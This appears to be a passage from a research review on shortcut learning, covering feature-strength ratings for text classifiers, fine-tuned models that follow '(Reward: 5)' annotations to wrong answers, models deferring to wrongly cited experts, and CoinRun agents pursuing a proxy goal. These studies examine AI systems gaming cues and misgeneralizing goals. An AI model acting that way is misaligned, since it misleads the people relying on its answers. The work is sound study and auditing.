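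In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours helped predict the label. When both shapes were equally predictive, an image classifier relied more on the larger one. It could also rely more on a larger circle when the square predicted the label better. On Waterbirds, accuracy on birds with a mismatched background rose when the experimenters made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour.

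They also derived a rule for networks with one very wide hidden layer. Let a be the strength of a feature's signal, and let μ be the distance of each class's average from zero, measured in standard deviations of the noise. A higher μ means higher predictivity. If the hidden layer is linear, changing the strength of a signal does not bias the network towards either feature. If it uses ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

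a · μ.

A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. According to this rule, the model prefers the less predictive feature once its signal is about 24% stronger. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the preference but not its size, so we shouldn't expect the 24% threshold to hold in real networks.

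One of the approximations is that examples of the same class vary little. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped it and found that a linear network can favour the shortcut too. Their tool was the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which describes how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. The kernel can be broken down into patterns of output, called eigenfunctions, which a very wide network learns independently of each other. After training time t, the fraction of the error left in pattern i is

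exp(−η · λᵢ · t),

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue. A pattern with ten times the eigenvalue takes a tenth of the time to learn.

Lim and colleagues assumed that the examples form clusters, such as cows on grass or camels on sand. Patterns that correspond to large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. More surprisingly, they still dominate when training has finished. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles and have length 1, the final weight on the pattern for cluster k has size

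πₖ / (v + πₖ),

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data and v is the average variance within clusters. For an example, take shares of 47.5% for cows on grass and 2.5% for cows on sand. If v is zero, both weights are 1 and the imbalance does no lasting harm. If v is 0.5, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05, so the network responds about ten times as strongly to what is typical of the larger cluster.

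This is another cause of shortcut reliance, besides the maximum-margin tendency described for Waterbirds. Lim and colleagues proved that a linear network can still favour the shortcut when a strong penalty on large outputs counteracts that tendency.

They also measured availability on Waterbirds and CelebA by how well a set of labels lines up with the patterns that have the largest eigenvalues. Labels based on the shortcut lined up better than the correct labels. However, they chose the shortcut labels after looking at the network's predictions on test images, so this result explains a known failure but does not yet show that the measure can predict new ones. In this theory, a feature's availability also depends on how many examples share it. Lovering and colleagues' MDL separates availability from the number of examples, because they measure it on data made for that purpose.

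### Rating 37 text features

To find the relative extractability of two features, researchers have to measure both again for each new pair. It would be simpler if each feature had a single rating that predicted whether a model would use it over any other feature. In August 2026, a researcher tested this idea using an automated research system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A person designed the experiments and AI agents carried out most of the work.

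The researcher chose 37 yes-or-no features of text. Some were marks inserted by a program, such as a random string or a particular emoji. Others concerned style, such as formality or emotional tone, or content, such as whether a passage contains lies. Two features give a two-by-two grid. With language and code, for example, the four cells are:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | training, class X | test |
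| **English** | test | training, class Y |

Language and code both predict the class with 100% reliability in training, so neither is more "correct" than the other. In the test cells, the model labelled Spanish prose X and English code Y, which shows that it had learned to recognise the language.

Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 could form a full grid. The researcher ran each pair in both directions, so that in a second contest English code was one class and Spanish prose the other, for 1,326 contests in total. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model from Alibaba. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the right features. Both classes covered the same topics, so the model could not use topic to tell them apart.

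For each contest, the researcher compared full fine-tuning with linear probes. The main probe used the model's internal activations averaged over the passage. The result of a contest between features A and B, written D(A, B), is the average log-odds that the classifier follows A instead of B in the two test cells, measured in *nats* (natural-log units). A result of 3 nats means odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of A, and a negative result means the classifier favoured B.

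In one contest, the model learned to separate emotional passages full of lies from flat, truthful ones. It was then given a flat passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that underground engines cause the tides. The model favoured the "not emotional" class for this passage by 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1. For an emotional but truthful passage, it favoured the "emotional" class by 10.4 nats. The average margin for emotional tone over lying was 8 nats.

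*Feature strength* is a rating S for each feature, chosen so that

D(A, B) ≈ S(A) − S(B)

across all the contests. It works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. Only differences matter, so adding the same number to every rating changes nothing.

To test the ratings, the researcher left out one pair at a time, fitted the ratings to the other pairs and predicted the missing result. The predictions were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. Guessing would be right half the time, and predictions based on differences in vocabulary were right about 67% of the time. When feature A beat feature B and B beat feature C, A also beat C in 98.4% of cases with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes.

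The strongest features included the language of the passage and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, as in "h3ll0". Both are visible throughout the text. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (here, going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest, along with whether the writer refers to itself as an AI. This is a problem for anyone training a classifier to detect such behaviour, because if the lies in the training data also differ from the truthful passages in tone or format, the classifier will probably learn the tone or format instead.

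The gap narrowed when the researcher repeated the contests involving these features with Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model with 27 billion parameters. All of these features became stronger under fine-tuning, harmfulness by a good deal and the others by less. Lying and sycophancy still ranked low, and the probes generally improved less.

The rankings were similar in other models. In a sample of 100 pairs, rankings from four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters had rank correlations with the original of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. With an earlier set of 21 features, the same feature won under preference tuning with DPO as under supervised fine-tuning when the two features differed greatly in strength.

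### What the ratings measure

For probes, the reason a single rating works is fairly simple. Suppose the first feature moves the average activations by a vector a when it changes from no to yes, and the second moves them by b. The training classes differ in both features, so the probe learns to look along the direction a + b. In a test cell where the features conflict, the activations are displaced from the middle by (a − b)/2. The probe's score is therefore

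(a + b) · (a − b)/2 = |a|²/2 − |b|²/2.

The terms that involve both vectors cancel, leaving one number for each feature. The model uses the feature that moves the activations more. The researcher's measurements agreed well with this prediction, even for odd features such as text in capital letters.

Fine-tuning followed the activations less closely. For example, short planted strings were much stronger in fine-tuning than their small effect on the average activations would suggest. The model can learn to attend to a single informative word, but averaging over the passage dilutes that word's effect. Activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, predicted fine-tuning strength better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.63 for the passage average.

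Exaggerating the losing feature, for example by making every sentence a blatant lie, shifted the result towards it by 3.7 nats on average with fine-tuning but only 0.22 with probes. The shift reversed 58% of the close fine-tuning contests but did not reverse clear defeats.

A single strength rating for each feature also doesn't explain every result. The model used mood when it learned to separate confident, happy passages from hesitant, sad ones, but confidence when it learned to separate confident, sad passages from hesitant, happy ones. If only strength mattered, it would have used the same feature both times. Such reversals were exceptions, and the researcher found no general explanation for them.

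When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of fine-tuning runs ended with a model that gave the same answer to nearly every input, and so used neither feature. Repeating the training on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model used. A small difference in ratings is therefore a poor guide to which feature, if any, the next run will use.

The researcher reported that nobody had reviewed the code in detail, and was most concerned about the step that generated the passages, which had not been checked extensively. The researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct. The ranking is more trustworthy than the side results because it held across several models and training methods. However, the same process generated all the passages, so a flaw in it could have affected every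 result.

### The number of counterexamples and their share

In the tests so far, the two features were perfectly correlated. The researcher then added counterexamples in which the features disagreed, and labelled them according to the weaker feature, which made it the intended one. For both fine-tuning and probes, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their share of the data.

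Most earlier experiments with language models could not separate the effect of the number of counterexamples from the effect of their share of the data, because both changed together. If the number matters rather than the share, 50 counterexamples should help about as much among 100,000 examples as among 1,000. This would fit the results on HANS, where BERT learned something from a few hundred counterexamples in a set of 393,000.

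Nagarajan and colleagues' copying experiment suggests the opposite, since image classifiers relied more on the shortcut even though the number of counterexamples stayed the same. Pre-training may explain part of the difference, because a model that already represents the intended feature might need only a certain number of examples to start using it. No experiment covered here compares the two cases directly.

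The share of counterexamples must also matter when the labels are noisy, as in the coloured digits, because the best rule then depends on how reliable the shortcut is. In the Redwood contests, the intended feature was right on every training example, so using it remained the best rule however rare the counterexamples were.

Another way to break the correlation is to add one whole missing cell to the training data and test on the other. Suppose code is the intended feature. The training data would then contain Spanish code and English code in class X and English prose in class Y, leaving Spanish prose for the test. A rule based on language alone no longer fits, because English passages appear in both classes. But the rule "X if the passage is code or Spanish" still fits the training data, and it gives the wrong answer on Spanish prose. The same problem arose for GPT-2 with the prompts that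 contained only the intended feature.

Adding the third cell moved nearly every pair towards the intended feature, usually by 10 to 20 nats, but it made hardly any difference when the shortcut was leetspeak. The model got the fourth cell right in 69% of cases and failed systematically when the shortcut was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended feature. In most of the failures, the intended feature was a behaviour such as lying. Covering three of the four cells is therefore least likely to work for the weak features that a safety classifier has to detect.

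### Naming the intended feature in the prompt

In the main contests, the researcher asked the model only whether a passage belonged to class X or Y. The researcher also tried stating the task in the prompt, for example by telling the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. The training examples and labels did not change, so they still favoured neither feature.

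With fine-tuning, naming a feature moved the model towards it in the large majority of the 1,326 conditions. This usually happened even when the model had been favouring the other feature, which is the case that matters in practice. The model used some of the strongest features slightly less when they were named, perhaps because there was little room for an increase. With the 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked well even for lying. The method resembles inoculation prompting, discussed later, which names an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model shows less of it afterwards.

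The instruction barely helped the probes, even though it came before the passage and could have influenced how the model processed the text. The instruction changed which feature the model used in its answer, but it hardly changed the passage activations that the probes read. Someone who cannot remove a correlation from the training data may therefore do better to fine-tune a classifier with a clear description of the task than to fit a probe.

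## Multiple-choice questions with an annotation on the correct option

In the Redwood contests, both features were properties of the passage the model had to classify. Fine-tuning data can also contain information about the answer itself, such as a reward model's score (a rating from a model trained to judge answers) or a leftover quality label. Jia and Wu tested what a language model learns when its input includes such an annotation and every training label is correct.

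Their main data set was CommonsenseQA, which has everyday-knowledge questions with five options each. For the misleading test, they moved "(Reward: 5)" from the correct option to a randomly chosen wrong one. A toy question shows the format:

| Options for "What is 2+2?" | Training version | Misleading test version |
|---|---|---|
| (A) 3 | (Reward: 0) | (Reward: 0) |
| (B) 4 | (Reward: 5) | (Reward: 0) |
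| (C) 5 | (Reward: 0) | (Reward: 5) |
| Correct answer | B | B |

A model that does the sum answers B both times. One that follows the annotation answers B in training and C in the test.

Jia and Wu used LoRA to fine-tune three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 questions. They repeated the training with other words in place of "Reward", including the nonsense word "Florp". The table shows how often each model chose the wrong option that carried the annotation.

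| Word in the annotation | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Score | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Temperature | 99.7% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Florp | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| No annotation in training | 16.4% | 12.7% | 12.3% |

With the annotation removed, the models in the first four rows averaged 72–78% accuracy, 2 to 8 points below models trained without annotations. Someone who tested them on ordinary questions would notice slightly lower accuracy but not the models' dependence on the annotation.

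Without the annotation, the models could answer most of the questions they got wrong in the misleading test. Jia and Wu checked this on 294 questions by comparing the scores Qwen3 and Gemma gave to each option letter. On about 80% of the questions, the correct letter scored highest without the annotation, and the marked wrong letter scored highest with it.

### What counts as the annotation

The result with "Florp" shows that the models did not need to associate the word with being right, but the word's meaning still mattered at test time. When Jia and Wu took the Qwen3 model trained with "Reward" and changed only the word in the test questions, it followed "points" on 96% of questions, "Florp" on 81%, "Temperature" on 55% and "Cost" on 23%. This ranking is not general, because it differed between models and prompt formats.

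The same Qwen3 model also followed annotations in formats it had not seen in training. It chose a wrong option marked "(Quality: High)" on 80% of questions and one marked "[Score: 9/10]" on 98%. In another test, the cue was a short description added to the correct option, with no number or label. After training on this cue, Qwen3 chose a wrong option that had such a description on 99.8% of questions, compared with 5.6% for a control model. This kind of cue is perhaps the most likely to occur by accident, since people who write test questions may describe the correct option more fully than the others.

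An explicit "(Correct answer)" tag usually overrode the reward annotation. When the tag marked the right option and the reward a wrong one, Qwen3 followed the reward on 13.8% of questions, averaged over three training runs. An earlier run had given 78.6%, but Jia and Wu could not reproduce that figure, even with the original training code, and withdrew it. They had kept no record of the software environment, so the cause of the discrepancy remains unknown. The near-total dependence on a perfectly reliable annotation is better supported, because it recurred in every model with three training runs. Many of the side experiments, including the changes of word and format, used only one run.

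### How reliance grows with reliability

Jia and Wu varied the annotation's reliability, p. For each training question, the annotation marked the correct option with probability p and a random wrong one otherwise. The label was always correct. They ran the most detailed version on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems that they converted to multiple choice.

The low-reliability comparison used p = 0.5, which is still twice the uninformative level for four options. The marked option is right half the time, and each of the others is right one sixth of the time. A model that could not do the task at all would raise its accuracy from 25% to 50% by following the annotation. But for a model that already answers most questions correctly, the annotation is much weaker evidence than its own answer.

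The cue-follow rate rose steeply at high reliabilities and came close to 100% at p = 1. Jia and Wu summarised the rise with logistic curves, which have an S shape. In its simplest form, such a curve is

cue-follow rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−4.4 · (p − m) / w)),

where m is the midpoint, at which the rate is one half, and w is the width, the increase in p that takes the rate from 10% to 90%. The fitted midpoints were between about 0.86 and 0.94 and the widths between 0.14 and 0.27. To take an invented case within those ranges, a curve with a midpoint of 0.90 and a width of 0.20 gives a cue-follow rate of 10% at p = 0.80 and 90% at p = 1. Making a fairly reliable cue slightly more reliable can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal.

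For three levels of cue reliability, they trained each model three times. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K without the cue, along with midpoints from a separate fit to these repeated runs.

| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-free accuracy, p = 0.90 | 66.8% | 80.8% | 68.9% |
| Cue-free accuracy, p = 0.95 | 62.6% | 71.2% | 61.8% |
| Cue-free accuracy, p = 0.98 | 56.8% | 60.8% | 53.0% |
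| Midpoint of the cue-follow curve | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Gemma started to rely on the annotation later than Qwen3 and Llama did. The order of those two changed from run to run, so the difference between their midpoints means little.

Cue-free accuracy on GSM8K was 81–87% at p = 0.5 but only 32–41% at p = 1, so the p = 1 models had either lost much of their ability to answer without the cue or never acquired it. Accuracy did not collapse this way on CommonsenseQA or on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. On ARC-Challenge, going from p = 0.5 to p = 1 raised Qwen3's cue-follow rate from 5% to 95% but lowered its cue-free accuracy only from 91% to 86%. Testing the models without the cue would therefore have revealed a problem on GSM8K but almost nothing on the other two datasets.

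Jia and Wu do not explain the difference, because the GSM8K and CommonsenseQA experiments also used different prompt templates and training settings. It may have arisen because the models had more to learn on GSM8K. Before fine-tuning, they got 9–16% of the maths questions right when they had to answer briefly, and more than half of their outputs contained no readable answer. If the annotation supplies every answer during training, the model can learn to answer in the required form without getting better at choosing the right option.

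The size of the LoRA adapter made little difference. An adapter's *rank* sets how many parameters it has. The cue-follow rates at ranks 2 and 32 were within 10 points at all but one reliability. A fourth model, Olmo-3-7B, showed the same pattern on GSM8K at eight ranks from 2 to 2,048. Its average cue-free accuracy fell from 79% at p = 0.5 to 35% at p = 1. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the model's parameters, accuracy fell similarly, from 89% to 32%, but the model began to follow the cue at a higher reliability. Each of these settings had a single run.

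### A test of the switching point

In the cow and camel example, the best rule was to follow the background when its reliability p was greater than q, the model's accuracy without it. We can compare this switching point with how real models behave on GSM8K.

The example had only two classes, but the number of options turns out not to matter. Suppose there are k options, the annotation marks option A, and the model's own working points to option B. If A is correct, the annotation is right and the working has produced one particular error out of k − 1. If B is correct, it is the other way round. The odds of A against B are therefore

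p · (1 − q)/(k − 1) : q · (1 − p)/(k − 1),

and k − 1 cancels. The model should still follow the annotation when p is greater than q, as long as the two make independent errors and spread them evenly over the wrong options.

The models trained at p = 0.5 give an estimate for q of 0.81–0.87. The measured midpoints are 0.86–0.94, so the models switched at roughly the predicted reliability or somewhat above it. (The agents in the next section have a threshold nearer 80%.) The ARC-Challenge results are also compatible with the rule, since Qwen3 ignored a cue that was less reliable than its own answers and followed one that was more reliable. But with only two reliabilities tested, we can't tell where it switched.

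The match can only be rough, partly because q is an average and questions differ in difficulty. In an invented example, a model has a 98% chance of being right on 60% of the questions and a 65% chance on the rest, so its average accuracy is about 85%. With a 90% reliable annotation, the best rule is to follow it on the hard questions and ignore it on the easy ones, which gives a cue-follow rate of about 40%. The rate passes one half only when p exceeds 0.98. Variation in difficulty could explain why the curves rise gradually and why their midpoints are higher than the average accuracy.

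It is also unclear which value of q to use. At p = 0.90, Qwen3's cue-free accuracy had already fallen to 67%. With q set to that figure, the model should have switched well before its midpoint of 0.89. But relying on the annotation may itself have caused the fall in accuracy.

Finally, the rule leaves out how easy each feature is to use, and Hermann and colleagues found that networks can over-rely on an easy shortcut. The models did not switch below q, though we might expect them to, because a mark beside an option is easier to read than a maths problem is to solve. The effect of the mark being easier to use and the effect of variation in question difficulty may partly cancel each other. A better test would use easier and harder sets of questions, with everything else the same, and check whether the midpoint moves with q.

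### When few examples carry the annotation

A perfectly reliable annotation can have a large effect even if few training examples contain it. Jia and Wu trained Qwen3 and Gemma on 6,000 CommonsenseQA questions, a small share of which carried the annotation. The table shows accuracy when the annotation marked a wrong option.

| Share of questions with the annotation | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
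| 0% | 66.8% | 81.5% |
| 1% | 49.6% | 47.8% |
| 2% | 43.8% | 22.6% |
| 5% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 8.0% |

The second row is the mixture mentioned earlier, with 61 annotated questions. Across the last four rows, cue-free accuracy stayed at about 88% for Qwen3 and 81% for Gemma. The models seem to have learned to follow the annotation only when there was one. The size of the drop from 0% to 1% is uncertain because each setting was run only once and the models in the first row were evaluated on a larger test set. The number of annotated questions and their share also rose together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Jia and Wu mention research on data poisoning in which a nearly constant number of malicious examples was enough to poison a model, whatever the size of the data set.

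Jia and Wu also mixed annotated questions into Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers. The control model, Qwen3 fine-tuned on Alpaca alone, had not been trained on annotated questions, yet it followed the annotation to the wrong option on 60% of questions. Adding 5% annotated questions raised this to 86%. Models trained on unannotated CommonsenseQA followed the annotation only 12–16% of the time. Qwen3 may therefore have had some tendency to follow the annotation before fine-tuning, which training on plain questions suppresses and training on annotated ones preserves or strengthens. They did not measure how often the original models followed the annotation in their generated answers on CommonsenseQA, so the size of each effect is unknown.

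Independent experiments on text classification also found that a meaningless cue can have a strong effect. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a single irrelevant token, such as a date, into training texts of one class, then added it to all 25,000 test texts. A model trained with the token in every text of class 0 put 24,686 of the test texts in class 0, and one trained with it in every text of class 1 put 24,488 in class 1. A model trained on clean texts split them 14,003 to 10,997. The token also affected the model when only a quarter to a half of the training texts carried it, though even a quarter is far more than the 1% in Jia and Wu's smallest mixture.

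### Instructions and preference tuning

Telling the models at test time to ignore the annotation hardly helped. Qwen3 still followed the misleading annotation on 291 of 300 questions, compared with 296 without the instruction, and Gemma followed it on all 300. Jia and Wu tried only one wording in one run, so other prompts might do better.

They also put the instruction into every training example, and the cue-follow rate stayed above 99%. The annotation was still right on all of these examples, so the model was never penalized for following it. The correlations in the Redwood contests were equally perfect, but describing the intended feature in the training prompt usually did shift the model towards it. The annotation may be a much stronger cue because it points directly to an answer.

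For preference tuning, Jia and Wu trained Qwen3 with DPO on the same annotated questions, using the correct letter as the better answer and a random wrong letter as the worse one. The trained models began to write out their reasoning and reached the length limit before answering, so Jia and Wu recorded which option letter had the highest score as the next token. They also varied β, a setting whose higher values keep the model closer to its original behaviour during training.

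| Training | Marked wrong letter scores highest |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99% |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 81% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 62% |

At β = 0.5, the letter A scored highest on every question with or without the cue, so the measurement was uninformative. The other two results show that preference tuning with DPO can also create dependence on the cue. They do not show that DPO is safer than supervised fine-tuning, because its learning rate was a tenth as large and nobody measured the finished answers. A later section covers other comparisons between the two methods.

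### Moving the cue as well as removing it

Jia and Wu turn their tests into a procedure for auditing a fine-tuned model:

1. List every field the model can see that might predict the answer, such as a score, rating or quality label.
2. Test the same questions with the field removed, on the correct option, on a wrong option and on every option.
3. Record cue-free accuracy, accuracy with the misleading cue, the cue-follow rate and the share of outputs with a readable answer.
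4. Compare the results with those of a model trained without the field.

Each placement of the annotation can reveal something the others don't. When every option had "(Reward: 5)", Qwen3 and Llama were still 80% and 74% accurate, but Gemma fell to 37%. The Gemma models averaged 78% with the annotation removed, so that test alone would not have uncovered this failure.

A cue-follow rate needs the control in Step 4 because even models with no special training can follow hints often. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B, then added a sentence attributing a wrong answer to some source. They counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly. When the source was "a subject expert", the models switched to the wrong answer 41% of the time, ranging from 17% for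 GPT-5.4 to 66% for Gemma. When the source was most people who had seen the question, they switched 12.5% of the time. Believing an expert can be reasonable, so not every switch is a failure. But an auditor who found a 40% cue-follow rate after fine-tuning could not attribute it to the training data without checking the original model.

Counting only questions the model first got right also removes many ordinary errors. Across four kinds of source, GPT-5.4 gave the suggested wrong answer on 21% of questions but switched from the right answer to the suggested one on only 10%. Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often an irrelevant sentence caused the same switch, so the lowest rates may be mostly noise.

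A matched control can correct for such background effects. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, used one for models that answer questions about images. They define a model's reliance on a cue as

error when the cue suggests the wrong answer − error after a matched edit that does not mislead.

To measure reliance on text, for example, they pasted the name of an absent object onto a photograph. As a control, they pasted the name of an object that was present. Reliance measured this way on 100 images predicted which of nine other models would be fooled by physical stickers, with a rank correlation of 0.93. It also predicted which of 18 models would report absent objects when shown unedited photographs. Editing images can therefore reveal weaknesses that matter outside the artificial test.

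They then estimate a model's error on new data as its ordinary error plus its reliance on the cue multiplied by the share of questions where the cue misleads. In tests where the cue misled on most questions, choosing a model by this estimate instead of by ordinary error lowered error from 30.4% to 18.8% on two image collections, but it did not help on a third. Reliance on text and reliance on the surrounding scene were not clearly related across models, so an auditor has to test each cue separately.

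The position of the cue matters too. In *consistency training*, a model learns to give the same answer with and without a hint. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of this training, all of which placed the hint before the question. Among hints that the original model followed about equally often, one version removed 82% of Llama's cue-following when the hint came before the answer options but only 17% when it came after them. Hints that named the correct answer also lost about as much influence as wrong ones. A test with only wrong hints in the usual position would have missed both problems, so an audit should vary the position and include correct hints.

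### Test sets that share the shortcut

Many researchers test a model on a data set from another source instead of editing the cue. This works only if the correlation is weaker there, and it may not be. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined models trained on the SQuAD data set that answer a question by selecting words from a passage. One known shortcut in this task is to choose words that are close to words from the question.

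For each of five such shortcuts, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not, and measured a model's reliance as the relative drop in accuracy between the two groups. They then ranked the models by reliance and by accuracy on five data sets from other sources, and compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 when the rankings agree on every pair of models and around 0 when they are unrelated.

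Three of the five data sets gave correlations above 0.7. The other two, SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, gave 0.25 and 0.09, well below the 0.70 for SQuAD's own validation set. Choosing the top model on NaturalQuestions could result in an average reliance 23% higher than the least reliant model's.

To find out whether the data sets shared shortcuts, Štefánik and colleagues trained a new model on each one and measured its reliance on the shortcuts known from SQuAD. Every model relied on at least some of them. Those trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost about 15–16% of their accuracy when a shortcut did not work, compared with 3% for the model trained on SQuAD. On a test set where a shortcut works, following it can raise a model's score.

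But shared shortcuts do not fully explain the poor rankings. TriviaQA had some of the strongest shortcuts but gave the best ranking of the five, and nobody knows why. Good performance on an unfamiliar data set is therefore weak evidence against shortcut reliance unless someone has checked that the data set contains questions on which the shortcut fails.

### Finding shortcuts that nobody suspected

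A cue has to be identified before it can be moved. *UNMASK* describes an automatic search for shortcuts in text data. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. For example, one program checks whether the second sentence of a pair contains a negation. Statistical tests then select the patterns that predict a label and confirm them on separate data. On MultiNLI, this reduced 625 candidates to 10, including word overlap and negation.

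A pattern can predict the label without the model using it, so the next step is to test the model on examples that contain the pattern but whose correct label is not the one associated with it. The pattern passes the screen if the model gives the associated label more often on these examples than on examples without the pattern. In effect, this measures the cue-follow rate on natural counterexamples, with a control. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa. The screen would not work on Jia and Wu's main training data, which has no counterexamples because the annotation is always on the correct option. An auditor would have to create them by moving the annotation to an incorrect option.

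A pattern can pass the screen without causing the errors, because examples that contain it may differ in other ways. A language model therefore rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and the procedure measures how far the probability of the label associated with the pattern falls. A person checked 100 of the accepted rewrites and found that 94 had kept the correct label. The rewrites confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa. The pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label was not confirmed for either model, but it had only 27 usable rewrites, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

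In film reviews, which served as a check, words such as "excellent" and "terrible" predict the label well but are also part of the task itself. The edits confirmed none of 13 such patterns as a shortcut.

The patterns can also replace hand-made group labels. On CivilComments, refitting BERT's last layer on groups defined by the confirmed patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as Kirichenko and colleagues reached with hand-labelled groups. The search can find only patterns that a short program can test, so it misses most shortcuts based on topic or style. Because one rewrite often removes several overlapping patterns at once, the measured effect of each pattern is an upper limit on its own effect.

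## Reinforcement learning: agents that choose a tool because of a cue

A shortcut such as an annotation beside a multiple-choice option points directly to an answer. In reinforcement learning, a shortcut can also affect what a model does before it answers, because training reinforces the actions that came before a reward, including those that didn't contribute to it.

### CoinRun

An early case comes from CoinRun, a platform video game whose levels are generated by a program. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin, which is normally at the far right. Going to the right-hand end therefore earns the same reward as going to the coin. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels and then tested it with the coin in random places.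 The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The network was trained from scratch rather than fine-tuned, so it had to learn from the same levels how to see, jump and choose a destination. It had no earlier knowledge of coins that a few counterexamples could have led it to use, so its results are weak evidence of how many counterexamples a pre-trained model needs.

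Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the levels. The larger this share, the less often the agent reached the end of a test level without the coin. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) includes the same chart. A reader, adamShimi, commented that placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels had cut these misses to about a third, but also that agents trained with random coins died or got stuck more often. An agent that dies on the way can't miss the coin at the end, so the fall in misses may slightly overstate the improvement.

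Counting collected coins can also overstate how much an agent pursues the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the original experiment. Their agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it had been running into coins by accident. They also found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to learn to collect it wherever it was.

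A few per cent of counterexamples is not always enough to stop an agent from relying on a cue. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents from scratch in simple mazes, where a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in one corner. Ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of training levels. The threshold was also about 10% in a second maze game, and about 1% in a third.

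They also proved a theorem that explains why rare counterexamples can fail to correct an agent. Suppose the reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behavior in a share α of the levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α in average reward. If training stops within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, such an agent may count as fully trained. For instance, if 2% of the levels are counterexamples, training that stops within 0.03 of the best average cannot rule out such an agent. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Whether it happens depends on what the network learns easily.

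Their remedy resembles JTT. It trains more often on the levels with the most *regret*, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible one. In the cheese maze, every version of this method worked with 1% counterexamples. But the method depends on a good estimate of the best possible reward. In the game with the most complicated task, a poor estimate made one version do worse than ordinary training.

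### Web searches for maths problems

The closest counterpart with a pre-trained model is an experiment on *agents*, here meaning language models that can call tools while they work on a question. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. The model could search the web or run Python code by writing a query or code between special markers. The system then ran what the model had written and added the result to the text.

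The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 maths problems from a collection called DeepMath, which usually benefit from Python. Yang and colleagues attached a cue to all the factual questions and none of the maths problems. They tried three cues in separate runs:

- a line of invented metadata, "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]"
- the tag "[REFERENCE]"
- an instruction to put the final answer between "answer" tags, a format common in systems that look up documents

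None of these says whether a question needs a search.

The training method was *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question. The model made eight attempts at each one, and an attempt earned a reward of 1 if the final answer was right and 0 otherwise. GRPO then gives attempt i, with reward rᵢ, an *advantage* of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

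Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. If two of the eight attempts are right, each of those has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.6. An attempt's advantage applies to everything the model wrote in it, including its tool calls, whether or not they helped.

To measure reliance on the cue, Yang and colleagues tested each maths problem with and without it and subtracted the two search rates:

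extra searches = search rate with the cue − search rate without it.

The result is in percentage points. They tested on new DeepMath problems and on GSM8K, which was not in the training data.

| Cue on the factual questions in training | Extra searches, DeepMath | Extra searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer" tags | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| Web index line | +19.9 | +39.2 |
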